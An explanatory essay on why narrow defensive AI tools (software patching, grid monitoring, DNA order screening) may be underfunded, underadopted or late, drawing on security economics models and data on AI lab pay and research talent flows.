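# Funding, incentives and adoption gaps for narrow defensive AI tools

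## What are narrow defensive AI tools, and what would it mean for them to be underbuilt?

A narrow defensive AI tool is an AI system built and tested for one protective task, such as repairing flaws in software, watching the network that runs a power grid, or checking orders for synthetic DNA. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, train large general models for many tasks and sell them to almost anyone. Over the past few years, several writers on technology and security have complained that the world has too few narrow defensive tools, doesn't use the ones it has, or will get them too late. These complaints usually appear together, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

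Some narrow defensive AI tools are already widely used. In *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Nouri (2025) points to the models banks use to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds and the filters that catch phishing emails that fixed rules miss. Nobody needs to campaign for these, since a bank that blocks a fraudulent payment generally saves its own money. Nouri wants the US government to extend this approach to cybersecurity, biosecurity and disinformation. In those areas, much of the harm from a failed defence falls on people other than the buyer, which is one reason to suspect that organisations won't buy such tools on their own.

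One example is an AI system that repairs software. It searches a program's source code for mistakes that an attacker could use and tries to confirm each suspected mistake by making the program misbehave. It then writes a correction and reruns the program's tests to check that nothing else has broken. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a competition for such systems called the AI Cyber Challenge, which Nouri credits with showing that they can find and fix flaws automatically.

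A different kind of tool monitors a utility's control network, the computers that open valves and trip circuit breakers. Engineers train it on the grid's ordinary readings so that it can raise an alarm before equipment is damaged, such as when a program starts running silently at a substation or voltages move oddly. Because it compares current activity with normal operation instead of a list of known attacks, it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But a storm or a repair crew may also look abnormal, and operators who get too many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

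The DNA screener checks each customer's order before the DNA is made. It compares the requested sequences with a regularly updated database of fragments from dangerous organisms, and halts production if it finds a toxin gene or a suspicious combination. Simple matching is enough to catch plain copies, but a trained model is useful when someone has rewritten a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles the original.

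In all of these cases, "narrow" describes the task and the testing more than the technology inside. A patching system may ask a general model hundreds of times to correct a piece of code, but its makers still judge it only by how many real flaws it repairs properly. Nouri wrote in August 2025 that off-the-shelf chatbots won't defend the grid or screen DNA orders, whereas specialised systems can. That contrast seems too sharp if the specialised system is built on a chatbot's model. Often the specialists add the utility's own readings, the pathogen database, the authority to stop a machine and the measured error rates, rather than the model itself. Spending on narrow tools is also hard to count, because some of the money that goes into general models improves the tools built on them.

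### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

The software case has the most vocabulary, which is easiest to learn by following a single flaw. The flaw used here is invented but ordinary.

Imagine a free library (code that other programs use) for opening image files. Thousands of products contain it, including phone apps, a viewer for hospital scans and the display software in a pumping station. Two unpaid maintainers review, fix and release the code. When the library opens an image, it copies the caption into a space in memory that holds 256 characters, without checking the caption's length. A longer caption spills into the neighbouring memory, and whoever wrote it has some control over what it overwrites. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use.

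Discovery happens when somebody notices the missing check. At this stage the vulnerability is only a suspicion, since another part of the program may already refuse long captions. Validation means showing that the problem is real, usually by producing an image that crashes the program. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability to attack a system, such as an image that gives the attacker control of the computer. The file that convinces a maintainer the problem is real also gives an attacker a starting point for an exploit.

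The finder now writes to the maintainers in private. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret for an agreed period, often 90 days, so that the maintainers can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The finder then publishes the details, and this deadline keeps the maintainers from putting off the fix indefinitely. During this process, the flaw also gets a CVE record, a numbered entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.

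The patch, the change that removes the vulnerability, may be two lines long. The maintainers still have to check that it closes the hole and doesn't ruin images with legitimately long captions. Releasing the new version can then increase the danger, because anyone can compare it with the old code, see where a length check was added, and work out what was wrong. The manufacturer of every product that contains the library has to add the new version and ship an update, which the owner of each machine has to install. A phone may install it overnight, but the pumping station's operators have to wait for a day when they can switch the display off. If a product's manufacturer has gone out of business, the product may never get the fix.

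Remediation is this whole process, from learning of a vulnerability to having the fix running on the affected machines. AI can speed up discovery, validation and patch drafting, but the pumping station gains nothing until the fix is running on its machines. Meanwhile, attackers can also use AI to find vulnerabilities, and with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, they can do so without a company watching. Nouri sees no practical way to stop a determined person from turning such models into weapons once they are released.

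### Building the protective technology first

The idea that society should deliberately develop protective technology ahead of dangerous technology is older than any of these tools. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named it "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that bans could be relied on, because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and with the worst technologies a single breach could be fatal. He argued that people have more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

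Bostrom's leading example was nanotechnology, where he feared tiny self-copying machines. He argued that defences should be in place before many independent powers have the means of attack, because it is extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading once many people have it. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

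Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took up the idea in a November 2023 essay under the label d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential; "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin (2025) returned to it a year later in *d/acc*. The programme covers physical, biological and cyber defence, as well as what he calls info defence, meaning tools that help people judge what is true. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, observes that Buterin puts more weight on accelerating defence than on slowing offence, while Bostrom had stressed both.

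Buterin adds a political condition. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the right people are in charge, because he thinks central authorities are often the source of the risk. A DNA screener that a single government agency ran in secret could pass Bostrom's test but fail this condition. Buterin accepts the drawback that tools nobody controls are hard to charge for. Many of them therefore need public-goods funding, which is money for things that benefit everyone and have no natural business model.

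The main objection to classing tools as defensive is that many serve both attack and defence. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples. A country that feels safe behind a missile shield may be readier to strike first, and an army that has vaccinated its own soldiers could release the disease. Bostrom listed both surveillance and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies that reduce risk, though Nielsen suspects few people today would class superintelligence that way. Nielsen thinks these distinctions matter because funders already use the category to decide where money goes, and a wrong label could make matters worse.

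Of the three tools above, the software system is the most exposed to this objection, because everything it does before it writes the patch is also what an attacker would do. An attacker with a copy could use it to find ways to break into systems. The grid monitor has little offensive use. The DNA screener has some, since a person with a private copy could keep rewriting a dangerous sequence until it passed. Nielsen grants that the direction is often reasonably clear for current technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials. His doubts are mostly about long-run bets on new technologies.

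Buterin conceded much of this in the 2023 essay. He wrote that some technologies fall on both sides and that the same technology may play different roles at different times, but that the word "freedom" also has blurred edges and people still use it. In the sequel he looks for tools that are naturally more effective at building and protecting than at destroying. This seems right as a defence of the principle, but it is less help to a funder assessing a single application, who needs to know whether that particular tool favours protection or destruction.

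The answer also depends on the field. Bostrom treated advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security. Moulange, who writes on biological security, disagrees about biology in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. Software that designs new proteins is about as useful for making a disease worse as for blocking it, and because a pathogen spreads by itself and a vaccine doesn't, helping both sides equally still leaves defenders behind. He prefers tools such as forensic software that can tell whether and where someone engineered an organism. He also passes on two useful questions from Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND: how long would a rival state need to turn this technology into a weapon, and how long would a well-funded terrorist group need?

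The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety, who told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, so accelerating beneficial technology would not be enough. His sequel therefore supports legal liability for harm and, if something stronger proves necessary, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He regards both as stopgaps that give defences more time to develop. This brings him much closer to Bostrom, who wanted slowing as well as acceleration from the start.

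### Three claims inside one word

"Underbuilt" can mean, first, that these tools have a funding gap, where people spend less on a protective tool than its total benefit to society would justify. Nouri makes a related claim when he writes that far more money goes to capability than to safety. He gives no figures, and even with them, the comparison wouldn't show whether safety is underfunded. Car makers spend more on engines than on seat belts, but we can't tell from that ratio whether they spend too little on seat belts.

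Better evidence would show what another million dollars would achieve. The funding gap is real if competent teams with working prototypes keep failing to find a funder, or if small grants have repeatedly produced protection worth many times their cost. The claim would be weaker if funders had money left over and too few credible applicants, which would point to a shortage of people, or if new grants mostly paid for near-copies of products already on sale.

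An adoption gap is the difference between the protection that existing tools could give and the protection in use. As Moulange puts it, "The tool isn't the defence." He has read too many papers promising that new software will accelerate vaccine development, and he wants to know whether anyone checked that vaccine developers need it, that it beats what they already have, that they have heard of it, and that they can get it running in less than a month. The small utilities, school systems and local governments that Nouri lists as needing help with deployment also face an adoption gap. A water company with nobody to install existing monitoring tools won't benefit from a grant to build another.

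Low usage alone doesn't establish an adoption gap, because non-users may have tried the tool and found it useless. Moulange proposes randomised trials in which some expert defenders get the tool and others don't, to measure how much better the first group does its job. Researchers already use this design to measure how much AI helps undergraduates with laboratory biology. There is an adoption gap if a tool does well in such a trial but few of the people it would help are using it. If the tool makes no difference, the non-users were right not to use it, and the money would be better spent on a different tool.

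The remaining claim is that the protection comes too late. Under the test drawn from Bostrom's sequence, building, checking and installing a defence has to take less time than the matching means of attack takes to spread. Suppose a freely downloadable model can find the caption flaw in March and the pumping station installs the fix in September. The defence would be six months late even if every tool involved had been generously funded and every operator willing.

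Testing this claim requires knowing when a capability first appeared, when anyone could get it, when the patch came out, and when most of the affected machines were running the patch. The claim is stronger if attackers regularly break in before most machines are patched, and weaker if fixes are regularly in place before the capability spreads. Buterin's rule of thumb for the spread is that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, but he presents no data for it. An absence of attacks is hard to interpret, because the defence may have arrived in time or attackers may simply have had easier targets elsewhere.

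## Why would a market pay too little for defence?

One reason a market might pay too little for defence is that protective tools also benefit people who don't pay for them. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. If an intruder shuts down a water company's pumps, the company's accounts show its lost revenue but not the losses of the town that goes without water. A public good is something that one person can use without using it up, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. A patch to a free software library is a public good because copying it costs almost nothing and the maintainers publish it for everyone.

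Suppose that 5,000 firms use such a library, and that each expects to lose $400 a year through a flaw nobody has found yet. An audit that would find and remove the flaw costs $200,000. Together the firms would save $2 million in the first year, ten times the cost. But a firm that paid for the audit alone would spend $200,000 to save $400. Splitting the bill equally would cost each firm only $40, but a firm that refuses to pay still gets the repaired library as long as the others cover the cost. If enough firms refuse for that reason, the audit never happens, although all 5,000 would be better off with it.

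This result depends on how the price of the audit compares with the largest stake any single firm has in it. If one of the firms is a cloud company that expects to lose $300,000, it will buy the audit for its own sake and the other 4,999 will benefit for free. If an AI system brings the price down to $300, any one of the firms has reason to pay.

### Who free-rides on whom

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian analyses who bears the cost when several parties depend on one system. Each party chooses how much effort to contribute, bears the cost of that effort, and benefits if the system works. More effort makes the system more reliable, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. Varian compares systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the smallest effort anyone makes (the weakest link), and on the largest (the best shot).

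Reviewing shared code is close to the total-effort case, since each hour of checking adds to what others have already checked. Let v be the value a participant places on a working system, c its cost per unit of effort, and P′ the gain in reliability from one more unit. The participant stops when v × P′ = c. Whoever has the highest ratio of value to cost wants the most reliability, and once that participant has supplied it, the others have no reason to add anything, so they free-ride, enjoying the benefit without paying. For two participants together, the work should continue until (v₁ + v₂) × P′ = c, so the system always ends up less reliable than it should be. A firm with a lot to lose may also pay for an audit that another firm could have done more cheaply.

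The shortfall grows with the number of users. If all users are alike, their total effort stays the same however many join, while the ideal amount keeps rising. On this reasoning, a library with 5,000 similar users gets no more auditing than one with 50. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, reach a similar result for users who differ only in their costs, in which the user with the lowest cost supplies all the effort and ignores the benefit to everyone else. Varian finds that having users act in turn never makes a total-effort system more reliable and sometimes makes it less so, since whoever moves first can visibly do nothing and leave the job to the next.

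A reference database of dangerous DNA sequences is closer to the best-shot case. If ten groups each build one, screeners will want the most complete, and the other nine add little unless they contain something it lacks. Varian finds the same result here as for total effort, with one participant doing too little work and the rest free-riding.

Screening across the whole DNA industry is a weakest-link problem, because a customer refused by four companies can go to a fifth. A careless company can't free-ride on the careful ones, since their extra effort doesn't make up for its carelessness. The others have no reason to be stricter than the laxest company, so they match it. Varian finds no shortfall in effort if all participants have the same costs and values and settle on the best outcome open to them. Shortfalls come from differences between participants. If they all value reliability equally,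 the ideal effort depends on their average cost, but the actual effort depends on whoever has the highest cost. Money to improve the system should then go to that participant.

This is less reassuring for DNA screening than it sounds, because Varian counts only the participants' own gains and losses. Most of the harm from an engineered disease would fall on people outside the companies that make DNA, so even identical companies would screen too little.

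A single software flaw can involve more than one of these cases. Writing the patch is a best-shot problem, because one good patch is enough for everybody. But if one unpatched machine lets an intruder into a whole network, the network's safety depends on whoever installs the patch last. A grant for writing patches therefore addresses a different failure from a grant for helping slow installers.

### How much one organisation should spend

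Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of a single organisation's security budget in 2002. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, sets it out compactly. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one, and let v be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the organisation spends nothing. Its expected loss is then vL. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z), which economists call the breach function. The organisation picks the z that maximises the loss it avoids minus the money it spends:

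(v − S(z)) × L − z

It should stop where one more dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two families of breach function, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending, z*, has a ceiling:

z* ≤ vL / e ≈ 0.37 × vL

Under these conditions, an organisation should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss it expects.

If a hospital expects to lose $2 million a year to attacks if it does nothing, its spending ceiling is about $0.74 million. Gordon and colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include losses that fall on others. Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* that counting these outside losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of their value. If the same attacks would cost patients, insurers and neighbouring hospitals another $3 million,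 the hospital's ceiling would rise by up to about $1.1 million, to roughly $1.84 million.

To work out how much to spend, the hospital needs a particular breach function as well as a ceiling. If every $400,000 spent halves the remaining risk, the hospital should spend about $717,000 when it counts only its own losses and about $1.25 million when it counts everyone's. The additional $529,000 would prevent about $866,000 of expected harm, but only $346,000 of that would be the hospital's own. A hospital that looks after its own budget therefore won't spend the extra money, even if it understands the risk perfectly.

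Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 per cent limit for only two classes of breach function, though people often quote it as if it held everywhere. The classes are S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every breach function in which more spending always helps, but by less and less. Willemson showed that it doesn't. In his main counterexample, S = v(1 − z/b)^k until spending reaches b, where the risk disappears. As k falls towards 2, the best level of spending approaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. He then adjusts the tail of the curve so that the risk never quite reaches zero, as the original model requires, without changing the result. Without the technical requirement that S have a continuous second derivative, k can fall towards 1 and the best level approaches 100 per cent. Kjell Hausken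 had published counterexamples earlier, but his breach functions departed further from the original conditions.

Physical equipment makes it easier to see how this could happen. If a utility has 100 old controllers and an attacker is equally likely to try any of them, each replacement, including the last, removes 1 per cent of the original risk. If replacing all 100 costs slightly less than the expected loss, the utility should do it.

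The 37 per cent ceiling holds if each further dollar removes a constant or falling share of the remaining risk, as in both of Gordon and Loeb's families. With the controllers, that share rises instead, until the last replacement removes all the remaining risk. Maréchal and colleagues also cite a 2012 proof by Yuliy Baryshnikov that the ceiling holds in general, but Willemson's functions are counterexamples, so the proof must depend on some narrower condition.

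Willemson adds that there is no reason to assume Gordon and Loeb's families of breach functions describe any real system, so the hospital's dollar figures are only illustrations. The direction of the result is much more reliable, because counting more of the losses never lowers the best level of spending, whatever the shape of the breach function.

### When neighbours and attackers respond

Gordon and Loeb model one organisation deciding alone. In *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, Lelarge and Bolot (2008) model many organisations, each deciding whether to buy protection, in a network where a computer worm spreads from one to the next. In the case they plot, an unprotected organisation has a 1 per cent chance of direct infection and an average of ten neighbours. Each infected neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of passing on the worm. If nobody buys protection,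 Lelarge and Bolot's equations imply that about 99 per cent of the network becomes infected.

Suppose that perfect protection costs a tenth of the loss from an infection. Under the equations, about 81 per cent of organisations then buy it. The other 19 per cent go without because their neighbours' purchases have cut their risk of infection to 10 per cent, so the tool would save them no more than its price. Total costs would be lowest with about 86 per cent protected, but free-riding raises them by only about a tenth.

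A weak tool can leave the network much worse off. Suppose it prevents direct infection but does nothing against infected neighbours, and costs half a per cent of the loss from an infection. If everyone else has it, no infection can start among them, so the buyer faces only the 1 per cent risk of direct infection, and removing that risk is worth the price. If nobody else has it, the neighbours will almost certainly infect the buyer anyway, so the purchase is wasted. The network can therefore settle with everyone protected or no one protected, and no single buyer can move it from one to the other. Subsidising enough early buyers could move it to full protection, because the rest would then buy without help.

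Lelarge and Bolot also found that improving a tool can reduce its use. Once the tool protects its users well enough, some of them stop using it and rely on their neighbours to use it instead. Falling sales of a better tool therefore don't prove that buyers have misjudged it.

A worm spreads in the same way whatever its victims buy, whereas human attackers change their methods. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, let the attacker choose a strategy too, and found that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model implies. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, takes up the same contest for AI. In his model, an attacker's AI makes attacks stronger against everyone, and it also wears down whatever defences are in place. If a defender is good at detection, for instance, the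 attacker invests in evasion. The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

In this formula, q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, and h is how much the attacker's AI strengthens attacks. The defender's investment in AI is d, s is the range of warning signals available to the defender, and δ is how effective each unit of defence remains. As the attacker invests, h rises and δ falls. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

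In an invented example, the chance of a breach is 20 per cent, and a defensive tool with δds = 3 cuts it to about 6 per cent. If attackers adapt so that the tool works half as well, the chance rises to 9 per cent. If their attacks also become twice as strong, it rises to 17 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without the tool. The tool still halves the risk, but the risk is well above the 6 per cent the buyer paid for.

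A lower return doesn't by itself mean that the market spends too little. In the cases Bono plots, the defender's best response when attackers use more AI is to invest more. His argument about market failure concerns attackers who choose among many possible victims. One firm's stronger defences may just divert the attacker to another firm, so firms could be spending more on protecting themselves than is best for society. But they spend too little on pooling their warnings, because an alarm at one company helps others recognise the same campaign.

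Bono calculates how much pooling alarms could help a single organisation. Suppose it has ten systems to watch and a fixed capacity for processing alarms. If staff handle each system's alarms separately, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times as large as if they combine them fully. Combining them at a tenth of full strength cuts that factor to about five. Bono leaves out the cost of combining them, and he acknowledges that he hasn't formally derived the extension to many organisations. He also offers no data, so the claim that there is too much private defence and too little shared detection is best treated as a hypothesis.

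### Buyers who can't judge quality

Buyers of security often don't know how well the tools work, though we have assumed so far that they do. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, credit the computer scientist Ross Anderson with showing that many security failures come from bad incentives rather than technical limits. The people who could fix a problem often don't pay for the damage it causes. Anderson and Tyler Moore later argued that unequal information also undermines security, since a seller usually knows much more about a product than the buyer can find out.

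This can drive out good products. Suppose there are two monitoring tools for power grids. The good one costs $90,000 to supply and is worth $120,000 to a utility. The bad one costs $20,000 and is worth $30,000. A utility that can't tell them apart, and thinks either equally likely, will offer no more than $75,000. The maker of the good tool can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. Utilities work out that only the bad tool remains, and the price falls to $30,000 or less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car.

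Narrow AI tools seem quite exposed to this problem. A grid monitor's false alarm rate depends on the grid it watches, so a utility may learn little from a good demonstration elsewhere. The randomised trials that Moulange wants would help, but their results are also a public good, because every other utility could use the information that one utility paid for. A careful buyer can't learn much from general statistics either. Dykstra and Yurcik point out that nobody knows accurately how many data breaches happened last year, and that defenders adopt many measures without good evidence that they work across a large population.

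### What private money already buys

A large private industry sells security, which suggests that not all security is a public good. Maréchal and colleagues examined startup funding from 2010 to 2022 in 19 sectors related to cybersecurity. The average amount raised ranged from about $7 million in spam filtering to about $45 million in private cloud computing. Funding grew fastest in fraud detection, followed by cloud security. Overall, investors' returns were about the same as earlier researchers had found for other private companies. This is evidence against the idea that investors have overlooked many profitable security businesses, since neglected businesses should produce unusually high returns for the few who invest in them.

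The evidence has limits. The researchers had to estimate many missing valuations, and some of the sectors, such as artificial intelligence and blockchain, include many companies unrelated to defence. More importantly, investors' returns measure only what a company can charge for. A free patch that protects millions of machines may earn nothing, and if nobody writes it, a database of startups won't show the gap.

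Some researchers think that spending on prevention is already too high. A 2013 study by Anderson and colleagues, summarised by Maréchal and colleagues, found that the indirect costs of typical online fraud, such as spending on prevention, were about ten times the direct losses. Anderson and colleagues concluded, and repeated in 2019, that society should spend less on preventing attacks and more on responding to them and on law enforcement. This contradicts the general claim that the world spends too little on cyber defence, but it fits the theory of public goods. Arresting a criminal gang protects everyone the gang would have attacked next, but no single victim has reason to pay for the investigation.

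Comparing spending with losses is still a poor test, since effective prevention may be why losses are low. The same problem affects checking a real budget against the 37 per cent ceiling, which is a share of the loss the firm would expect with no protection at all. Nobody can observe that loss. Maréchal and colleagues cite an estimate by Sasha Romanosky that a typical incident costs a firm about $200,000, roughly what it spends on security in a year, but these figures do not show whether the firm is overspending.

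The claim of underfunding therefore needs to be narrower. Markets are likely to supply a tool when its buyer bears most of the loss, keeps most of the benefit, and can soon tell whether it works. A bank's fraud filter meets all three conditions, and the bank can judge how well it works by counting the fraudulent payments that get through. Spam filters and many of the products that companies buy to protect their own data come close to meeting them.

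The audit of the free library is different because no one can charge most of the people who benefit. Pooled warnings among rival companies have a similar problem if outsiders can use them too. A monitor for a pumping station is easy to sell, but the water company will weigh its price against only its own share of the loss. The US Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private firms may rationally underinvest because of such externalities, and that the spillovers may be especially large in critical infrastructure. A DNA company that screens its orders pays for the work and may lose customers, while nearly all the benefit goes to the public.

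These tools need different kinds of help. A subsidy, or liability for harm to others, could make the water company more willing to buy a tool that is already on the market. For the library, someone has to pay for the audit and for the maintainers' time to act on its findings.

The 5,000 firms could try to solve their own problem by forming a club with dues of $40. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) proves that no system of payments and rewards can always produce the best level of investment while keeping every member in by choice and never running at a loss, because a firm that leaves still benefits from the security the others pay for. Some clubs will still succeed, particularly when members who depend heavily on others' security pay those best placed to improve it. Where a club can't hold together, someone has to make membership compulsory or bring in outside money, such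 as a grant or a prize.

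## Do general-model laboratories draw away the people that defensive tools need?

Outside money can pay for an audit or a monitoring tool only if someone with the right skills will do the work. Machine-learning researchers and security engineers can also get very well-paid jobs at the laboratories that train general models. If those laboratories' hiring leaves too few people to build defensive tools, economists would call this crowding out.

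Laboratories can offer researchers high pay because they sell one product to very many customers. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A researcher who raised that by a hundredth of a per cent would have brought in $3.3 million. A smaller company that sold a network monitor to 200 hospitals for $50,000 each would have $10 million of sales, and the same researcher would have to raise them by a third to bring in as much. A group that gives its patching tool away would gain no revenue from the researcher's work.

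### Pay at laboratories, universities and agencies

Salary is the easiest part of pay to compare. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Cybersecurity Products* advertises $320,000 to $405,000 for engineers with at least seven years of experience. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives median university salaries from a 2025 survey answered by 134 computing departments. The job board that carries Anthropic's *Platform Security Engineering, Auditor* (2026) also publishes a median salary for the security engineer jobs it lists.

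| Job | Salary | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff software security engineer, Anthropic | $405,000–$485,000 | Advertised range, full year |
| Cybersecurity product engineer, Anthropic | $320,000–$405,000 | Advertised range, full year |
| Security engineers on an AI job board | $210,000 | Median of 126 adverts, full year |
| Full professor of computing | $203,943 | Median, nine months |
| Assistant professor of computing | $131,032 | Median, nine months |
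| University researcher in computing | $126,250 | Median, nine months |
| Postdoctoral researcher in computing | $66,504 | Median, nine months |

At the same rate over a full year, the median full professor would earn about $272,000 and the median assistant professor about $175,000. The bottom of Anthropic's pay range for product engineers is 18 per cent above the median full professor's pay and 83 per cent above the median assistant professor's. The university medians come from department averages, so they don't show what the best-paid individuals earn.

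The job board specialises in AI jobs, so its median is a poor estimate of pay at ordinary security firms. There is also no comparable figure for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or for CISA, the US government's lead civilian cyber defence agency. Neither can offer shares, so they probably pay much less than the laboratories, but measuring the gap would require their offers for the same work.

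Equity, meaning shares or the right to buy them, makes a much bigger difference than salary. OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The total was 46 per cent of revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, compared with about 6 per cent at 18 other technology companies. A few very large grants can pull an average far above what most employees receive. Calcalist also mentions one-time OpenAI bonuses that in some cases reached several million dollars, but these are extremes.

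Anthropic's equity pay is large too. The company recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* puts its workforce at 5,300 in September. Even if Anthropic had employed that many people since January, the expense would come to about $415,000 each in six months. That figure excludes restricted stock units, which are promised shares that Anthropic hadn't yet begun to count as an expense. These are accounting charges, and what employees eventually receive will depend on the share price.

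### Where new doctorates and professors go

Higher pay draws people away from defensive tools only if it changes where they work. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* tracks the first jobs of computing PhD graduates. Departments knew the type of employment for 1,515 of the 2024–25 US graduates. Of these, 61.7 per cent went to industry, 32.2 per cent to academia and 2.9 per cent, or 44 people, to government.

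Among departments that answered every year, industry's share was surprisingly flat, at 60.4 per cent in 2020, 63.1 per cent in 2022, 54.8 per cent in 2024 and 61.4 per cent in 2025. Over the same five years, the number of computer science doctorates from these departments rose by half, from 897 to 1,351, so the number of graduates going outside industry probably rose too. That growth may not last, because new admissions fell from 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025.

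These figures are too coarse to exclude crowding out. They cover all of computing, and "industry" includes banks and security firms as well as laboratories, so graduates could be switching from security firms to laboratories without changing the total. Departments didn't know what another 578 graduates were doing, so industry's share could be anywhere from 45 to 72 per cent. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* received responses from only 141 of the 226 departments and schools invited. The survey also misses much of the recent hiring boom, since Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024.

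Figures for AI specialists alone are older. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70 per cent of new AI doctorate holders go straight to industry. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* uses an earlier run of the same Taulbee Survey, so it has similar gaps. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) notes that the federal Survey of Earned Doctorates asks graduates directly and that more than 90 per cent respond, so it leaves fewer people unaccounted for.

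Few professors leave for companies in any one year. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments reported 267 losses in 2025. Of these, 105 people retired, 101 moved to another academic post and only 20 took a non-academic job. The same survey recorded 55 hires from industry, mostly into posts off the tenure track. The survey does not show who left, and the harm would be greater if the 20 included several leaders of defensive research. Another 11 professors switched to part-time work, and some may now spend the rest of their week at a company.

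Universities have more trouble recruiting. Of the 98 reasons departments gave for unfilled posts, 45 were that candidates had turned down the offer, and 21 were that the department couldn't find a suitable person. The survey doesn't record which jobs the candidates took instead. Newly hired assistant professors had a median salary of $128,000, slightly less than assistant professors overall, so departments don't seem to be raising starting pay much to compete.

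### CISA's losses

CISA has lost a much larger share of its people, but laboratories weren't the main cause. About 1,000 people left in the first months of 2025, including the two officials who oversaw the agency's Secure by Design programme, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025). MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says* gives headcounts of 3,300 in January 2025, 2,540 that May and 2,389 in March 2026. This is a fall of 28 per cent, a little less than the third that politicians and reporters usually quote.

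Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) attributes CISA's staff losses to buyouts and budget cuts. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* reports that the people cut included members of the agency's red team, who test defences by attacking them. Acting director Nick Andersen told Congress in March 2026 that six experts had resigned in a single day. He was describing the effects of a government shutdown in which staff were missing pay, and nothing in his account suggests that general-model laboratories drew them away.

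For a time, CISA's leaders weren't trying to replace everyone who had left. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen's predecessor, Madhu Gottumukkala, told a House committee in January 2026 that "we have the staff that we need". By June, the Homeland Security Secretary thought CISA probably needed about 600 more people, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The agency has since added more than 200 and expects to add over 400 more.

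The effect on defence is still unclear. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that Democratic members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, for a study. According to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*, they want to know how CISA's workforce has changed over five years and which programmes have suffered. To test whether general-model laboratories are drawing staff away, the study would also need to find out where the leavers went.

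### Would they have built defensive tools otherwise?

When a laboratory hires a security researcher, defence loses only if the researcher would otherwise have worked on defensive tools and the laboratory job does less to protect outsiders. The loss is smaller if somebody else fills the defensive job.

Suppose a laboratory hires 100 researchers, 20 of whom would otherwise have built defensive tools and produced ten units of protection each per year. If their replacements produce six units each, defence loses 20 × (10 − 6) = 80 units a year. The laboratory makes up for this if its 100 hires produce an average of 0.8 units each per year for outsiders. If nobody replaces the 20, the loss is 200 units a year, and the 100 hires have to average two units each.

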